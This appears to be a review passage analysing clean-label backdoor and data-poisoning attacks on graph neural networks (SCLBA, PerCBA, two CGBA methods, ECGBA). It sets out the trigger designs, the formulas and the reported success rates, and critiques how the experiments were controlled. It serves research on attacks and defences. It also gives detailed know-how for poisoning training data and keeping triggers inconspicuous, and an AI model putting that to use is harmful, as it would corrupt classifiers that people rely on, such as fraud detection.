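Even the middle figures may overstate the backdoor's effect. Sun and Dai's clean GCN was 64.60% accurate on NCI1, so ordinary errors alone could have produced an ASR of about 35%. On AIDS, a set of 2,000 molecules from HIV research, the random trigger had an ASR of only 19.64%. This result is easier to interpret because the clean model was 97.85% accurate.

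### Trigger size and shape

Increasing the trigger from five nodes to six raises its edge count by about half, from about 8 (out of 10 possible) to about 12. In *Connecting the dots*, Xu (2024) found that the ASR of label-flipping attacks with random triggers rose steadily as the trigger grew from 5% to 20% of the average graph. Meguro and colleagues don't give the size of the random trigger in their rerun, so a smaller trigger could account for part of their lower figures.

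On MUTAG, even rounding could change the outcome. The average graph has 17.9 nodes, and 20% of that is 3.6, so the trigger has three or four nodes depending on rounding. With three nodes, the probability that all three pairs are connected is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. If an edge is missing, the trigger is usually a chain of three atoms, which occurs in almost every molecule and so can't distinguish poisoned graphs from clean ones. Two researchers following the same instructions could therefore draw triggers of very different strength.

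In *Stealthy Yet Effective*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested several fixed subgraphs on the AIDS dataset under clean-label rules, with four trigger nodes and a poisoning rate of 5%. A random subgraph reached an ASR of 37.11%. The rarest small pattern in the dataset reached 84.37%, and the most common one only 1.80%. A fixed subgraph can therefore be enough, at least on this dataset, but its shape can matter a great deal, and drawing one at random doesn't guarantee a good shape.

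The victim's architecture affects how much a dense trigger stands out. Sun and Dai attribute the low success on GCN to the trigger's lack of node features, since message passing works on features. Suppose every atom has the feature 1. An atom in a ring has three links, counting its self-link, and a GCN layer with weight 1 gives it the value $3/3 = 1$. If a trigger consists of six atoms all joined to each other, each with one outside neighbour that has three links, the layer gives a trigger atom $6/7 + 1/\sqrt{21}$, or about 1.08. GIN adds without dividing, so its sums are 3 for the ring atom and 7 for the trigger atom. The trigger therefore stands out much more in GIN than in GCN, although real atoms have different features and further layers can enlarge the small difference in GCN.

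This fits the reruns. GIN had the higher ASR in all eight comparisons by Meguro and colleagues, and on all four datasets in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*. But Xu and Picek found GCN slightly ahead on both datasets. Something else in their experiment must have made the trigger easy for GCN to learn, or raised the ASR some other way.

### Differences that no one has isolated

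Pretraining is one possible explanation, since none of the later experiments describes starting from a model already trained on the clean data. Its effect could go either way. A pretrained model already recognises most target-class graphs, so it can fit their labels without learning the trigger. But if the rewiring makes those graphs unrecognisable, the model will misclassify them, and correcting those errors could lead it to learn the trigger, the one thing they have in common. Training the same model on the same poisoned set, with and without pretraining, would settle this.

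Whether the original graphs stay in the training set may matter too. Xu and Picek replace them with poisoned versions, whereas Meguro and colleagues' training formula adds poisoned graphs to the clean set. If the originals stay, the same molecule appears with and without the trigger under one label, which should make the model even less likely to rely on the trigger.

The choice of target class could greatly affect results on MUTAG, where one class has 125 graphs and the other 63. A model that always predicts the larger class is 66% accurate, and it also has an ASR of 100% without any backdoor if that class is the target. Meguro and colleagues avoid this by targeting the smaller class. Xu and Picek don't say which class they chose, and they report the drop in clean accuracy but not the accuracy itself.

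Their experiment also doesn't measure what share of triggered graphs the clean model assigns to the target class, which would be a simple control. Adding a dense group of edges to a molecule produces a graph unlike anything in the training data, and a clean model might put most such graphs in one class. If that happened to be the target class, the ASR would be high even if the model trained on the poisoned samples had learned nothing from them. The stricter counting rule doesn't rule this out, because it checks the clean model's prediction only before the attacker adds the trigger.

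## How can a trigger be fitted to whole graphs?

A random subgraph is not fitted to the graph that receives it. Meguro and colleagues instead calculate a separate set of edge changes for each graph. Sun and Dai use a kind of node that is rare outside the target class, without changing the edges.

### Moving graphs towards the other class

In graph classification, the readout turns each graph into one vector, its embedding, and the classifier uses only that vector. Meguro and colleagues change edges until graphs from the two classes have similar embeddings. The victim then trains on the altered target-class graphs and learns to assign this region of the embedding space to the target class.

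They measure the distance between two embeddings by cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$\ell(h_1, h_2) = 1 - \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\|h_1\|\,\|h_2\|}$$

The loss $\ell$ is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The attack has five steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Pick equal numbers of graphs from the target class and from outside it, and pair each non-target graph with the closest target-class graph still available.
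3. In each non-target graph, score every possible edge by how much flipping it should reduce the loss, then flip the $m$ edges with the highest scores. Flipping deletes an existing edge or adds a missing one.
4. Pair the graphs again and alter the target-class graphs in the same way, moving them towards the altered non-target graphs.
5. Add the altered target-class graphs to the training set with their original labels. At test time, submit the altered non-target graphs.

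The score is

$$\text{Score} = (2A - 1) \cdot \nabla_A\, \ell$$

where $A$ is 1 for an existing edge and 0 for a missing one, so $2A-1$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The gradient $\nabla_A\,\ell$ estimates how the loss would change if $A$ increased. If it is positive for an existing edge, deleting the edge should help. If it is negative for a missing edge, adding the edge should help. In both cases the score is positive.

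### One edge to delete and one to add

Suppose a non-target graph has two carbon and two oxygen atoms, with an edge between every pair except the two oxygens. Carbon has the features (1, 0) and oxygen (0, 1). A simple model adds each node's features to those of its neighbours, then sums over all nodes. The nodes contribute (2, 2), and each edge adds the features of both its ends. The carbon–carbon edge therefore adds (2, 0) and the four carbon–oxygen edges add (4, 4), so the graph's embedding is (8, 6).

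If the paired target-class graph has the embedding (6, 8), the loss is $1 - 96/100 = 0.04$. Its gradient with respect to the first embedding is (0.0168, −0.0224), so less carbon and more oxygen would lower the loss. Multiplying this gradient by what each edge adds to the embedding gives the edge's gradient.

| Edge | Exists? | Gradient | Score | Effect of flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon–carbon | yes | +0.0336 | +0.0336 | deletes it, which helps |
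| oxygen–oxygen | no | −0.0448 | +0.0448 | adds it, which helps |
| carbon–oxygen | yes | −0.0056 | −0.0056 | deletes it, which hurts |

With $m = 1$, the attacker adds the oxygen–oxygen edge. The embedding becomes (8, 8) and the loss falls to about 0.01. With $m = 2$, the attacker also deletes the carbon–carbon edge, which gives (6, 8) and a loss of zero.

Deleting only the carbon–carbon edge would also have reduced the loss to about 0.01, even though that edge had a lower score. The ranking is only an estimate because the gradient describes a very small change, whereas a flip adds or removes a whole edge. The score also doesn't account for whether the resulting graph is chemically possible. Here the new edge gives each oxygen three bonds, one more than it normally forms.

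### Why the non-target graphs come first

The poisoned training graphs should resemble the graphs that the attacker will submit later, so the attacker has to make the graphs for submission first. Meguro and colleagues add that this order lets the non-target graphs move far into the target region.

A simplified example shows why, with the embeddings as points on a line and the target class above 5. A non-target graph is at 4, its partner is at 10, and the flips can move either by up to 4. If the non-target graph moves first, it reaches 8, and its partner then moves down to 8. If the partner moves first, it drops to 6, and the non-target graph then moves up to 6, so both end much closer to the boundary. Meguro and colleagues don't report a test of the reverse order.

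### White-box results

The table shows the white-box results at a poisoning rate of up to 10%. The gain is the attack's ASR minus the random trigger's ASR under the same rules.

| Dataset | Model | ASR | Gain over random trigger | Clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | GCN | 61.01% | 24.0 points | 3.00 points |
| NCI1 | GIN | 68.51% | 20.2 points | 2.91 points |
| PROTEINS | GCN | 60.80% | 37.6 points | −0.71 points |
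| PROTEINS | GIN | 71.25% | 43.2 points | 3.45 points |
| DHFR | GCN | 60.65% | 33.8 points | 0.52 points |
| DHFR | GIN | 68.94% | 18.3 points | 2.30 points |
| MUTAG | GCN | 48.94% | 30.0 points | 3.15 points |
| MUTAG | GIN | 58.42% | 24.7 points | 2.89 points |

In all eight comparisons, the fitted trigger had a higher ASR but also lowered clean accuracy more. This is expected if the poisoned graphs enlarge the target region, because some clean graphs from the other class then fall inside it. The MUTAG test set has only about 38 graphs, so one extra error lowers accuracy by about 2.6 points.

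It is unclear how much of the ASR comes from the backdoor. Step 3 moves non-target graphs towards the target region of a model trained on clean data, so a clean model might already misclassify them. They would then be adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model. Meguro and colleagues don't report how the clean model classifies the altered graphs.

Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% increased the ASR by more than 40 points in the best case, which suggests that the poisoned training graphs matter. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the attacker picks as many non-target graphs as target-class graphs, so a higher rate also changes and enlarges the set of test inputs.

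These test inputs also favour the attacker. They are the non-target graphs to which the attacker's model gives the lowest probability of their own class, and the attacker designs the poisoned training graphs to resemble them. The experiment doesn't measure success on graphs that appear only after training. Meguro and colleagues don't state the value of $m$, so it is hard to judge how much of each graph they changed.

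### A rare kind of node as the trigger

A semantic trigger is a feature that occurs naturally in the data. *A Semantic Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Dai, Xiong and Cao, 2023) gives the example of a backdoored image model that classifies every green car as a bird. The paper's graph version uses a type of node, such as a chemical element, as its trigger and relabels graphs that already contain it. Sun and Dai adapted the idea to clean labels in an attack called SCLBA.

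To choose the node type, they calculate the degree centrality of every node in the non-target training graphs:

$$DC_i = \frac{d_i}{n-1}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, and $n$ is the number of nodes in its graph. In a chain of two carbons and a bromine, the middle carbon scores 2/2 = 1 and the two end atoms score 1/2 each, so carbon's total is 1.5 and bromine's is 0.5. Sun and Dai add up these totals over all non-target graphs and choose the type with the lowest sum. They reason that a model would otherwise associate the trigger with the wrong class.

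The rule mostly selects for rarity because it uses a sum rather than an average. In BZR_MD, a set of 306 compounds that bind to the benzodiazepine receptor, the average graph has 21.3 nodes and 225.1 edges, or about one edge for every pair of nodes. Almost every node therefore has a centrality near 1, so the sum is little more than a count of the nodes included in it.

In the AIDS dataset, Dai and colleagues found that the most common of 38 node types occurred in 1,570 of the 1,600 non-target graphs, while another occurred in only one. Sun and Dai don't name the types they used, but their rule favours rare types like the one found in a single graph.

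To poison the training set, the attacker picks target-class graphs at random and changes $t$ random nodes in each to the trigger type. The edges and the label stay the same. At test time, the attacker makes the same change to a non-target graph.

The rarity probably explains why such a small change can work. A GNN typically receives the node type as a list of zeros with a single 1, so each type has its own weights in the first layer. Only graphs that contain a type affect its weights directly. At a poisoning rate of 3% on AIDS, a type originally found in only one non-target graph would also occur in 48 target-class training graphs, so nearly every graph that affects its weights would push them towards the target class. A random subgraph has no weights of its own, because the same weights process every edge.

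### Results on five datasets

Besides AIDS, NCI1 and BZR_MD, Sun and Dai tested SCLBA on Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 compounds, and TWITTER, a set of 144,033 tweets whose nodes are words or emoticons. The victim model was a three-layer GCN. The table shows the ASR for one trigger node at three poisoning rates, and for three trigger nodes at a rate of 3%.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 1 node, 1% | 1 node, 3% | 1 node, 7% | 3 nodes, 3% |
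|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 97.85% | 97.80% | 98.20% | 98.80% | 100% |
| NCI1 | 64.60% | 74.01% | 96.13% | 99.88% | 99.56% |
| Mutagenicity | 74.42% | 75.51% | 91.16% | 98.36% | 99.65% |
| BZR_MD | 73.55% | 71.61% | 86.45% | 93.55% | 99.68% |
| TWITTER | 65.09% | 98.69% | 98.92% | 99.51% | 99.98% |

The poisoning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.65 points in these tests. Sun and Dai summarise the results as an ASR close to 99% at poisoning rates below 3%. But the only rate below 3% in their tables is 1%, where two of the five datasets come close to 99%. They needed three trigger nodes and a rate of exactly 3% to exceed 99% on all five.

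These rates are percentages of the whole training set, so the poisoned share of the target class can be much larger. On AIDS, the 48 graphs poisoned at a 3% rate are 15% of the target class. On BZR_MD, a 1% rate is only about two graphs.

The lower figures may overstate the attack's success because Sun and Dai don't say whether they left target-class graphs out of the ASR. In AIDS, 20% of the graphs belong to the target class, and the random subgraph scored 19.64%, about what a useless trigger would score if the test included every graph. If the BZR_MD test also included every graph, and all its target-class graphs kept their class, the ASR of 71.61% would mean that only about 45% of the non-target graphs changed class. The results for three nodes would hardly change.

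Two of the datasets also make the attack look easier than it might be elsewhere. On NCI1, the victim is a weak classifier (Morris and colleagues reached about 78% accuracy with GIN), which makes it more likely to learn a trigger. On TWITTER, the average graph has only four nodes, so three trigger nodes replace most of the tweet.

The result on the AIDS dataset is the most convincing. The clean model is almost always right, so a trigger could do little to improve its accuracy, yet replacing one atom in each of 16 training graphs gave an ASR of 97.80%. Sun and Dai don't report how the clean model classifies the same altered test graphs, which would still be helpful to know.

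### How natural is the trigger?

Sun and Dai argue that SCLBA is hard to notice because its trigger already occurs in the training data. However, this means the attacker's two goals conflict when a clean non-target graph contains the trigger node. The attacker wants the backdoor to send graphs with the trigger to the target class, but also wants the model to classify clean graphs as it would without the backdoor.

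Sun and Dai didn't test such graphs separately, but Dai and colleagues did for their label-flipping version. At a 3% poisoning rate on AIDS, NCI1 and PROTEINS, the backdoored model assigned about 99.9% of these unmodified graphs to the target class. Dai and colleagues count this as a success, since the attacker doesn't need to alter the input. They also excluded these graphs from the clean accuracy test, so the reported accuracy drop doesn't include these errors.

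The same might happen less often with SCLBA. Dai and colleagues choose a type that occurs in about as many non-target graphs as they plan to poison, then relabel most or all of those graphs, so the model trains on few examples of the trigger with a non-target label. In SCLBA, any non-target graphs that contain the trigger keep their labels and weaken its association with the target label, although there may be very few of them.

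The problem would hardly show in ordinary accuracy figures either. If the trigger type occurs in only one of the 2,000 AIDS graphs, that graph has a one in five chance of landing in the 400-graph test set. Misclassifying it there would lower accuracy by 0.25 percentage points, or by 0.05 points on average over many random splits.

Rarity also weakens the claim that the trigger is natural. A type that occurs once in 2,000 graphs is part of the data, but after poisoning it appears in dozens of graphs of one class. Counting atoms by class could reveal this without analyzing the edges. A more common type would look less suspicious, but more non-target graphs would then contain it and weaken the backdoor.

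The replacements may not produce plausible molecules. In most of the molecule datasets, edges stand for chemical bonds, and SCLBA keeps every edge when it changes an atom. Dai and colleagues use bromine to illustrate their attack, and bromine normally forms a single bond. The average atom in the AIDS dataset has about two neighbours, so putting bromine in a random position will often give it too many bonds. Sun and Dai don't check for this. Even if the new molecule is possible, it may have different biological effects, so its unchanged label could be wrong.

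### Edges or node types?

The two attacks require different things of the attacker.

| | Gradient-based attack | SCLBA |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | edges | node types |
| What the attacker must know | the training graphs and the victim's parameters, or a surrogate model | the training graphs, their labels and their node types |
| Same trigger in every graph? | no | yes, in random positions |
| Work for each new test graph | find a partner and calculate gradients | replace one to three nodes |

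SCLBA is far simpler to carry out. Choosing the trigger and poisoning the graphs took Sun and Dai about two seconds on average for the smaller datasets and 68 seconds for TWITTER. But unlike the gradient-based attack, SCLBA needs a rare node type, which some datasets lack. PROTEINS has only three node types, which stand for helices, sheets and turns. When Dai and colleagues added their trigger to PROTEINS graphs that lacked it, they replaced 16 nodes per graph and reached an ASR of 82%, even with false labels.

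The published success rates don't show which attack is stronger. On NCI1 with GCN, the gradient-based attack scored 61.01% and SCLBA scored 99.56%. But under Meguro and colleagues' stricter counting rule, SCLBA would probably have scored at most about 65%.

Wang and colleagues compare edges and features more directly, because their clean-label attack, DPSBA, changes both. It finds four influential nodes in each graph, then uses two small neural networks to generate new edges and features for them. The networks learn to make a surrogate model predict the target class while keeping the changes hard to distinguish from clean data.

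With 5% of the training graphs poisoned, DPSBA reached an ASR of 94.76% on AIDS and 73.93% on PROTEINS against GCN. Wang and colleagues also tested the attack with one network removed at a time. On AIDS, the ASR fell to 85.67% without the feature network but only to 93.66% without the edge network. On PROTEINS, it fell further without the edge network (to 69.08%) than without the feature network (to 71.80%).

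## How do changed node features become triggers?

A feature trigger is a set of fixed values that the attacker writes into a node's features. In a citation network, this could mean adding the same words to several papers. The attacker needs no new nodes or edges, but message passing still mixes the trigger with the neighbours' features.

Three clean-label attacks on node classification use feature triggers. PerCBA changes unlabelled nodes, while the other two, both named CGBA, change labelled nodes of the target class.

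### PerCBA: poisoning nodes without labels

In node classification, the training graph often contains many nodes whose labels nobody has provided. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PerCBA*, poison these nodes. Their attack has five steps:

1. Train the victim's model on clean data. The attacker uses this model directly, so they need to know its parameters.
2. Pick 100 unlabelled nodes that have no edges. If there are too few, take poorly connected nodes and cut their edges. PerCBA therefore doesn't always leave the edges alone.
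3. Set 60 features of each chosen node to 1. This is the trigger, and the choice of features made little difference in tests on Cora.
4. Add a perturbation that makes the node look to the model like a member of the target class.
5. Train the model further on the changed graph.

The perturbation $\sigma$ in step 4 is the solution of

$$\sigma_i = \arg\min_{\sigma}\; \left\| l(u_i^{\delta} + \sigma,\, \theta) - l(s_t,\, \theta) \right\|_2 \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|u_i^{\delta} + \sigma\|_2 < \epsilon$$

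$u_i^{\delta}$ is the node with the trigger, $s_t$ is a node of the target class, and $l$ is the model without its output layer. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step that brings the two nodes' hidden representations closer together, then scales the result back if it exceeds the limit. The attacker may change only 20% of the features.

The attacker also perturbs every other unlabelled training node, which is supposed to make the model less sensitive to small changes. These nodes receive $k_1\sigma$, and the 100 chosen nodes receive $(1-k_1)\sigma$. The weight $k_1$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a number $x$. Yang and colleagues recommend an $x$ between 0 and 0.5, which puts $k_1$ between 0.31 and 0.5. The supposedly clean nodes therefore get about a third to a half of their full perturbation. The reported poisoning rates count only the 100 nodes with the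 trigger, although the attacker perturbs far more nodes.

The table shows the ASR against GCN. DBLP is a network of academic papers, and Physics is a network of physicists. The Pubmed used here is a smaller version with 3,943 nodes.

| Dataset | Reported poisoning rate | ASR | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.6% | 60.20% | 73.78% | 70.77% |
| Citeseer | 3.0% | 34.08% | 66.25% | 65.85% |
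| Pubmed | 2.5% | 71.01% | 72.14% | 69.86% |
| DBLP | 0.5% | 89.62% | 78.54% | 76.22% |
| Physics | 0.2% | 90.48% | 91.15% | 90.21% |

The highest figure in the paper, 96.25%, comes from GraphSAGE on DBLP. The ASR also varied with the target class, from 39% to 79% across six target classes on Cora with GCN.

### Is PerCBA a clean-label attack?

PerCBA changes no labels because the nodes it poisons have none. A clean-label attack can normally poison only samples of the target class, but PerCBA's perturbation is designed for nodes that truly belong to other classes. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues poisoned nodes from one non-target class at a time.

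It is also unclear how the poisoned nodes affect training. In the standard method of Kipf and Welling, the loss covers only labelled nodes, so an unlabelled node can influence the model only by passing its features to a labelled one. A node without edges can't do this, so the 100 poisoned nodes would have no effect on the model's weights.

Yang and colleagues explain that the model tends to predict the target class for these nodes during training and gradually learns their features. This would work if the victim used the model's own predictions as labels for unlabelled nodes (pseudo-labelling), but Yang and colleagues don't describe such a training method. With pseudo-labelling, a paper on theory would enter the training labelled as, say, a paper on neural networks. That is close to a label-flipping attack, except that the false label comes from the model. Alternatively, the perturbations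 on the connected nodes may cause much of the attack's effect.

PerCBA does share the main advantage of clean-label attacks, since a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. *Persistent Clean-Label Backdoor on Graph-Based Semi-supervised Cybercrime Detection* (Yang, Li and Han, 2024) uses "clean-label" in the same loose sense for a similar attack on models that detect criminals in a network.

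### Xing and colleagues: copying the trigger from a real node

Xing and colleagues published the first attack called CGBA as a preprint in December 2023 and in a journal in 2024, under the title *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*. Attackers need access to the training data but no surrogate model. They find the target-class training node with the most neighbours and copy its largest feature values into the nodes they want to poison. At test time, they copy the same values into the node they want the model to misclassify.

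Suppose the best-connected node has the features (0, 0.3, 0.9, 0, 0.7) and the trigger covers two features. The trigger is then 0.9 in the third position and 0.7 in the fifth. Applying it to a node with the features (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0) changes them to (0.2, 0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7).

Xing and colleagues assume that large feature values are strongly linked to the class, so the model should easily learn to associate them with the label. They choose a well-connected node because its features should resemble those of many others, which would make the trigger less conspicuous. When they used the node with the fewest neighbours instead, the attack success rate rose for some classes and fell for others, so the number of neighbours seems to matter little for success.

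The rule makes less sense for Cora, where the raw features only record whether a word is present, so all the non-zero values are equal and none is the largest. Most Cora papers also contain too few of the listed words to fill the trigger. If its stated size of 0.05 means 5% of the features, the trigger covers about 72 words, while the average paper contains only about 18 of the words in the list. Xing and colleagues fill the remaining positions with random values, so much of the trigger probably doesn't come from a real node.

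The table shows their results for ChebNet, a GNN whose layers can reach nodes several steps away. They did not test GCN. Each ASR is an average over all possible target classes, at a poisoning rate of 4%. The node counts assume this rate refers to the whole training set. In the last column, the attacker puts the same values in random positions.

| Dataset | Training nodes | Poisoned nodes | ASR | ASR with random positions |
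|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | about 6 | 87.8% | 34.9% |
| Citeseer | 120 | about 5 | 98.9% | 51.0% |
| Pubmed | 60 | about 2 | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Flickr | 44,625 | up to 1,785 | 98.5% | 35.6% |

In a test with GraphSAGE at a poisoning rate of 6%, clean accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points for nearly every target class. On Flickr, however, overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on a small class. The smallest class has 1,742 training nodes, about 4% of the total, so a poisoning rate of 4% is enough to poison all of them. If the model then failed on every clean node of that class, as an image model did in Turner and colleagues' experiments, overall accuracy would barely fall.

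Xing and colleagues don't say whether the random positions stay the same from node to node. If the positions vary, the model has no fixed pattern to learn, and the attack would fail for that reason alone. The random positions therefore may not show that the trigger has to use features typical of the target class.

A second experiment avoids this problem by taking different features from the same node and keeping each in its original position. On Flickr, the largest values gave an ASR above 96% for six of the seven target classes. The smallest non-zero values and randomly chosen values both gave 0% for all but the two largest classes. For the largest class, even the smallest values reached 82.8%, perhaps because the model, which is right only about half the time on Flickr, assigns many unusual nodes to the most common class.

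### Xia and colleagues: training the trigger

*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents the second CGBA. Xia and colleagues call it the first clean-label attack on node classification, although PerCBA and the attack by Xing and colleagues are older. They train the trigger's values instead of copying them. The attacker knows the training data but not the victim's model, so the attack uses a two-layer GCN as a surrogate.

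The attacker first picks target-class nodes that the surrogate classifies with low confidence. They then use GraphLIME, a tool that estimates how much each feature of a node matters to a prediction, and average its scores over the poisoned nodes $V_p$:

$$\text{AIF} = \frac{1}{|V_p|} \sum_{x_i \in V_p} \text{GraphLIME}(x_i)$$

The trigger occupies the 5% of features with the highest averages, which is about 72 features on Cora, 185 on Citeseer and 25 on Pubmed. Every poisoned node gets the same values for these features.

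A small neural network with two layers produces the values. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a first version of the trigger. The attacker writes this version into all the poisoned nodes, calculates a loss on the surrogate and adjusts the small network to reduce it. The network then turns the current trigger into the next one, and the process repeats. The main part of the loss is

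$$L_c = \sum_{v_i \in V_p} \ell\left(f_\theta(v_i : g),\, y_t\right) + \sum_{v_j \in V_L \setminus V_p} \ell\left(f_\theta(v_j),\, y_j\right)$$

where $v_i : g$ is a node with the trigger $g$, $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The first sum is small when the surrogate confidently assigns the poisoned nodes to the target class. The second is small when it still classifies the other labelled nodes correctly.

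Two further terms keep the trigger inconspicuous. They use cosine similarity, written as sim, to compare each poisoned node with its neighbours $N(v_i)$ and with its own original features:

$$L_n = \sum_{v_i \in V_p} \sum_{v_j \in N(v_i)} \left(T - \text{sim}(v_i : g,\; v_j)\right) \qquad L_s = \sum_{v_i \in V_p} \left(K - \text{sim}(v_i : g,\; v_i)\right)$$

The full loss is $L_c + \lambda_1 L_s + \lambda_2 L_n$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much concealment counts. Xia and colleagues describe $T$ and $K$ as thresholds, but these formulas only subtract the similarity from them, so changing their values doesn't change which trigger gives the lowest loss. Yet in their experiments on Pubmed, the ASR fell when they lowered $K$, so their code probably contains a cut-off that the published formulas leave out.

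For datasets with binary features, the attacker's last step is to round each value to 0 or 1. Xia and colleagues do this for Citeseer but treat Cora as continuous. Unless the victim rescales the features, a Cora trigger could therefore contain fractions, which never occur in the raw data.

### The results on GCN

Xia and colleagues used 70% of the nodes for training, far more than the 20 per class that Xing and colleagues used in most of their tests. Xia and colleagues compared their attack with a version of Xu and Picek's, in which the attacker writes random feature values into random nodes.

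| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR | ASR of random trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2% (about 38 nodes) | 98.89% | 61.67% | 86.44% | 86.17% |
| Citeseer | 2% (about 47 nodes) | 98.89% | 40.56% | 75.78% | 75.37% |
| Pubmed | 1% (about 138 nodes) | 96.67% | 47.22% | 86.98% | 87.13% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and on Pubmed it rose slightly. The figures for the random trigger are harder to interpret because Xia and colleagues don't say whether they left target-class nodes out of the attack success rate. Pubmed has three classes, so if they included every node, a trigger with no effect could still have a success rate of around a third.

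CGBA may also have been tested on only a few nodes. Its three success rates exactly match 89, 89 and 87 out of 90, whereas the tenth of Pubmed set aside for triggered nodes contains 1,972. Averages over several small runs could also produce these rates. With so few nodes, the difference between Cora and Pubmed would mean little.

### Does it matter which features change?

On Pubmed, Xia and colleagues tested the choice of features by replacing the most important ones with random ones. The attack success rate was clearly lower, especially when the trigger covered few features.

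An earlier label-flipping attack, described in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Xue and Picek, 2021), also used GraphLIME to choose the features. But in that attack, changing the most important features worked slightly worse than changing random ones or the least important ones.

The labels could explain the difference. False labels force the model to learn the trigger, whichever features it occupies. When the labels are correct, overwriting the most important features makes the model more likely to learn the trigger, much as Turner and colleagues' changes to their images did.

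But important features also strongly influence the prediction at test time, even in a model that was never trained on the trigger. The experiment can't separate this effect from what the model learned from the poisoned nodes.

### Can an attacker edit labelled nodes?

Both versions of CGBA require the attacker to change existing labelled nodes of the target class, which Zhang and colleagues consider much harder than adding new ones.

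But the attacker may own suitable nodes. A fraudster could run ordinary-looking accounts for months, wait until the platform labels them as genuine, and then edit their profiles before the next round of training. This approach fits Xing and colleagues' method fairly well, since they poison any nodes of the target class. It is harder to use with Xia and colleagues' method, which uses a score to choose the nodes to poison. The attacker would have to own those nodes or settle for less suitable ones.

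Someone who prepares or stores the dataset could edit any node. That person might also be able to change the labels, but would have a reason not to if someone else checks them.

Even the owner of a node can't always set its features directly. In Pubmed, where each node is a paper, each feature is a weight calculated from how often a word occurs in the paper and in the whole collection. The attacker would have to write a text that produces the right 25 weights. They would have the same difficulty at test time, although by then they will usually own the node they want misclassified.

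### Would the trigger fool a clean model?

Suppose the target class is "neural networks" and the trigger adds the words "neuron", "perceptron" and "backpropagation" to a genetics paper. A model trained only on clean data might assign the paper to the target class. The trigger would then be an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and the attacker wouldn't need to poison anything. Removing the poisoned nodes from the training data wouldn't stop the attack.

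This suspicion applies to both versions of CGBA. Xing and colleagues build their trigger from the strongest features of a target-class node. Xia and colleagues go further and train theirs to make a clean surrogate model predict the target class. They train it on nodes that already belong to that class, but the same feature values may well have a similar effect on other nodes.

Their trigger may even leave the victim's model less to learn. If it raises the probability $p$ of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.99, the node's push on the model during training, $1-p$, falls from 0.4 to 0.01. Turner and colleagues did the opposite, making the poisoned examples harder to classify. The comparison isn't exact, because the victim starts with an untrained model, which doesn't give such high probabilities at first.

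A simple control would show how much of the reported attack success rate (ASR) is due to the poisoning. The researcher adds the trigger to the test nodes, classifies them with a model trained on clean data, and subtracts the rate at which this model assigns them to the target class from the reported ASR.

Image researchers have run this control. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), triggers designed on four surrogate models fooled a clean classifier 41% to 76% of the time and a poisoned one 82% to 97%. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), the highest success rate was 45.65% on the clean model and 98.98% on the backdoored one. Poisoning helped in both cases, but a large part of the success didn't depend on it.

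Neither Xing and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues report the control. Zhang and colleagues didn't include either version of CGBA in their comparison of attacks, so their results can't provide it either.

Tests with different poisoning rates give indirect evidence of how much the attack depends on poisoning. For most target classes on Flickr, the attack by Xing and colleagues was much less effective when they poisoned under 2% of the nodes, and improved rapidly above that rate. The trigger stayed the same, so poisoning must have been important there. On Pubmed, the attack success rate rose only slowly with the poisoning rate, partly because the rates they tested, from 1% to 6%, correspond to only about one to four nodes. Still, it would be surprising if two poisoned nodes were responsible for all of an 89% success rate, and a clean model might already misclassify many of the triggered nodes.

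Xia and colleagues also found that the ASR rose as they increased the number of poisoned nodes on Pubmed from 30 to 150. This suggests that the poisoning contributes to the attack's success, but they trained the trigger on the poisoned nodes, so having more of them may also have produced a better trigger.

PerCBA comes closest to having a control. In tests on Cora, Yang and colleagues found that the ASR was near zero before poisoning and rose rapidly afterwards. However, they don't say whether the test nodes carried the perturbation as well as the 60 changed features. They had calculated the perturbation on the clean model to move nodes towards the target class, so it should have changed that model's predictions at least some of the time. The near-zero ASR suggests that the test nodes carried only the 60 changed features, or that the perturbation was too weak.

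## How do injected nodes become triggers?

Both versions of CGBA overwrite the features of existing nodes. Other attacks leave those features unchanged and attach new nodes to the existing ones. In a citation network, for example, the attacker publishes a paper that cites an existing one.

The injected nodes need no labels because they affect the model only through the existing nodes they attach to, called hosts. In the training graph, every host belongs to the target class. ECGBA attaches one injected node to each host, and BA-Logic attaches three.

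### ECGBA: one new node per host

Fan and Dai introduced ECGBA in *Effective Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2024). Its selector uses a surrogate GCN to choose the hosts, and its generator produces the trigger node. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fan and Dai limited the trigger to one node for efficiency and chose hosts that the surrogate misclassifies. Training on such hosts makes the model more likely to learn the trigger.

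Zhang and colleagues describe the hosts as nodes that the surrogate wrongly assigns to the target class. Read literally, this means the hosts belong to other classes, so the model would learn to link the trigger with those classes instead of the target. More likely, the selector picks target-class nodes that the surrogate assigns to another class.

ECGBA did poorly against GCN in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, with an ASR of 34.77% on Cora, 37.46% on Pubmed, 39.47% on Flickr and 25.56% on Arxiv. Enyan Dai is an author of both papers, so the team is unlikely to have misunderstood the method. But Zhang and colleagues adapted it for the comparison by taking the hosts from the target-class training nodes, and kept the other settings. If they chose these nodes at random, they tested ECGBA without its selector.

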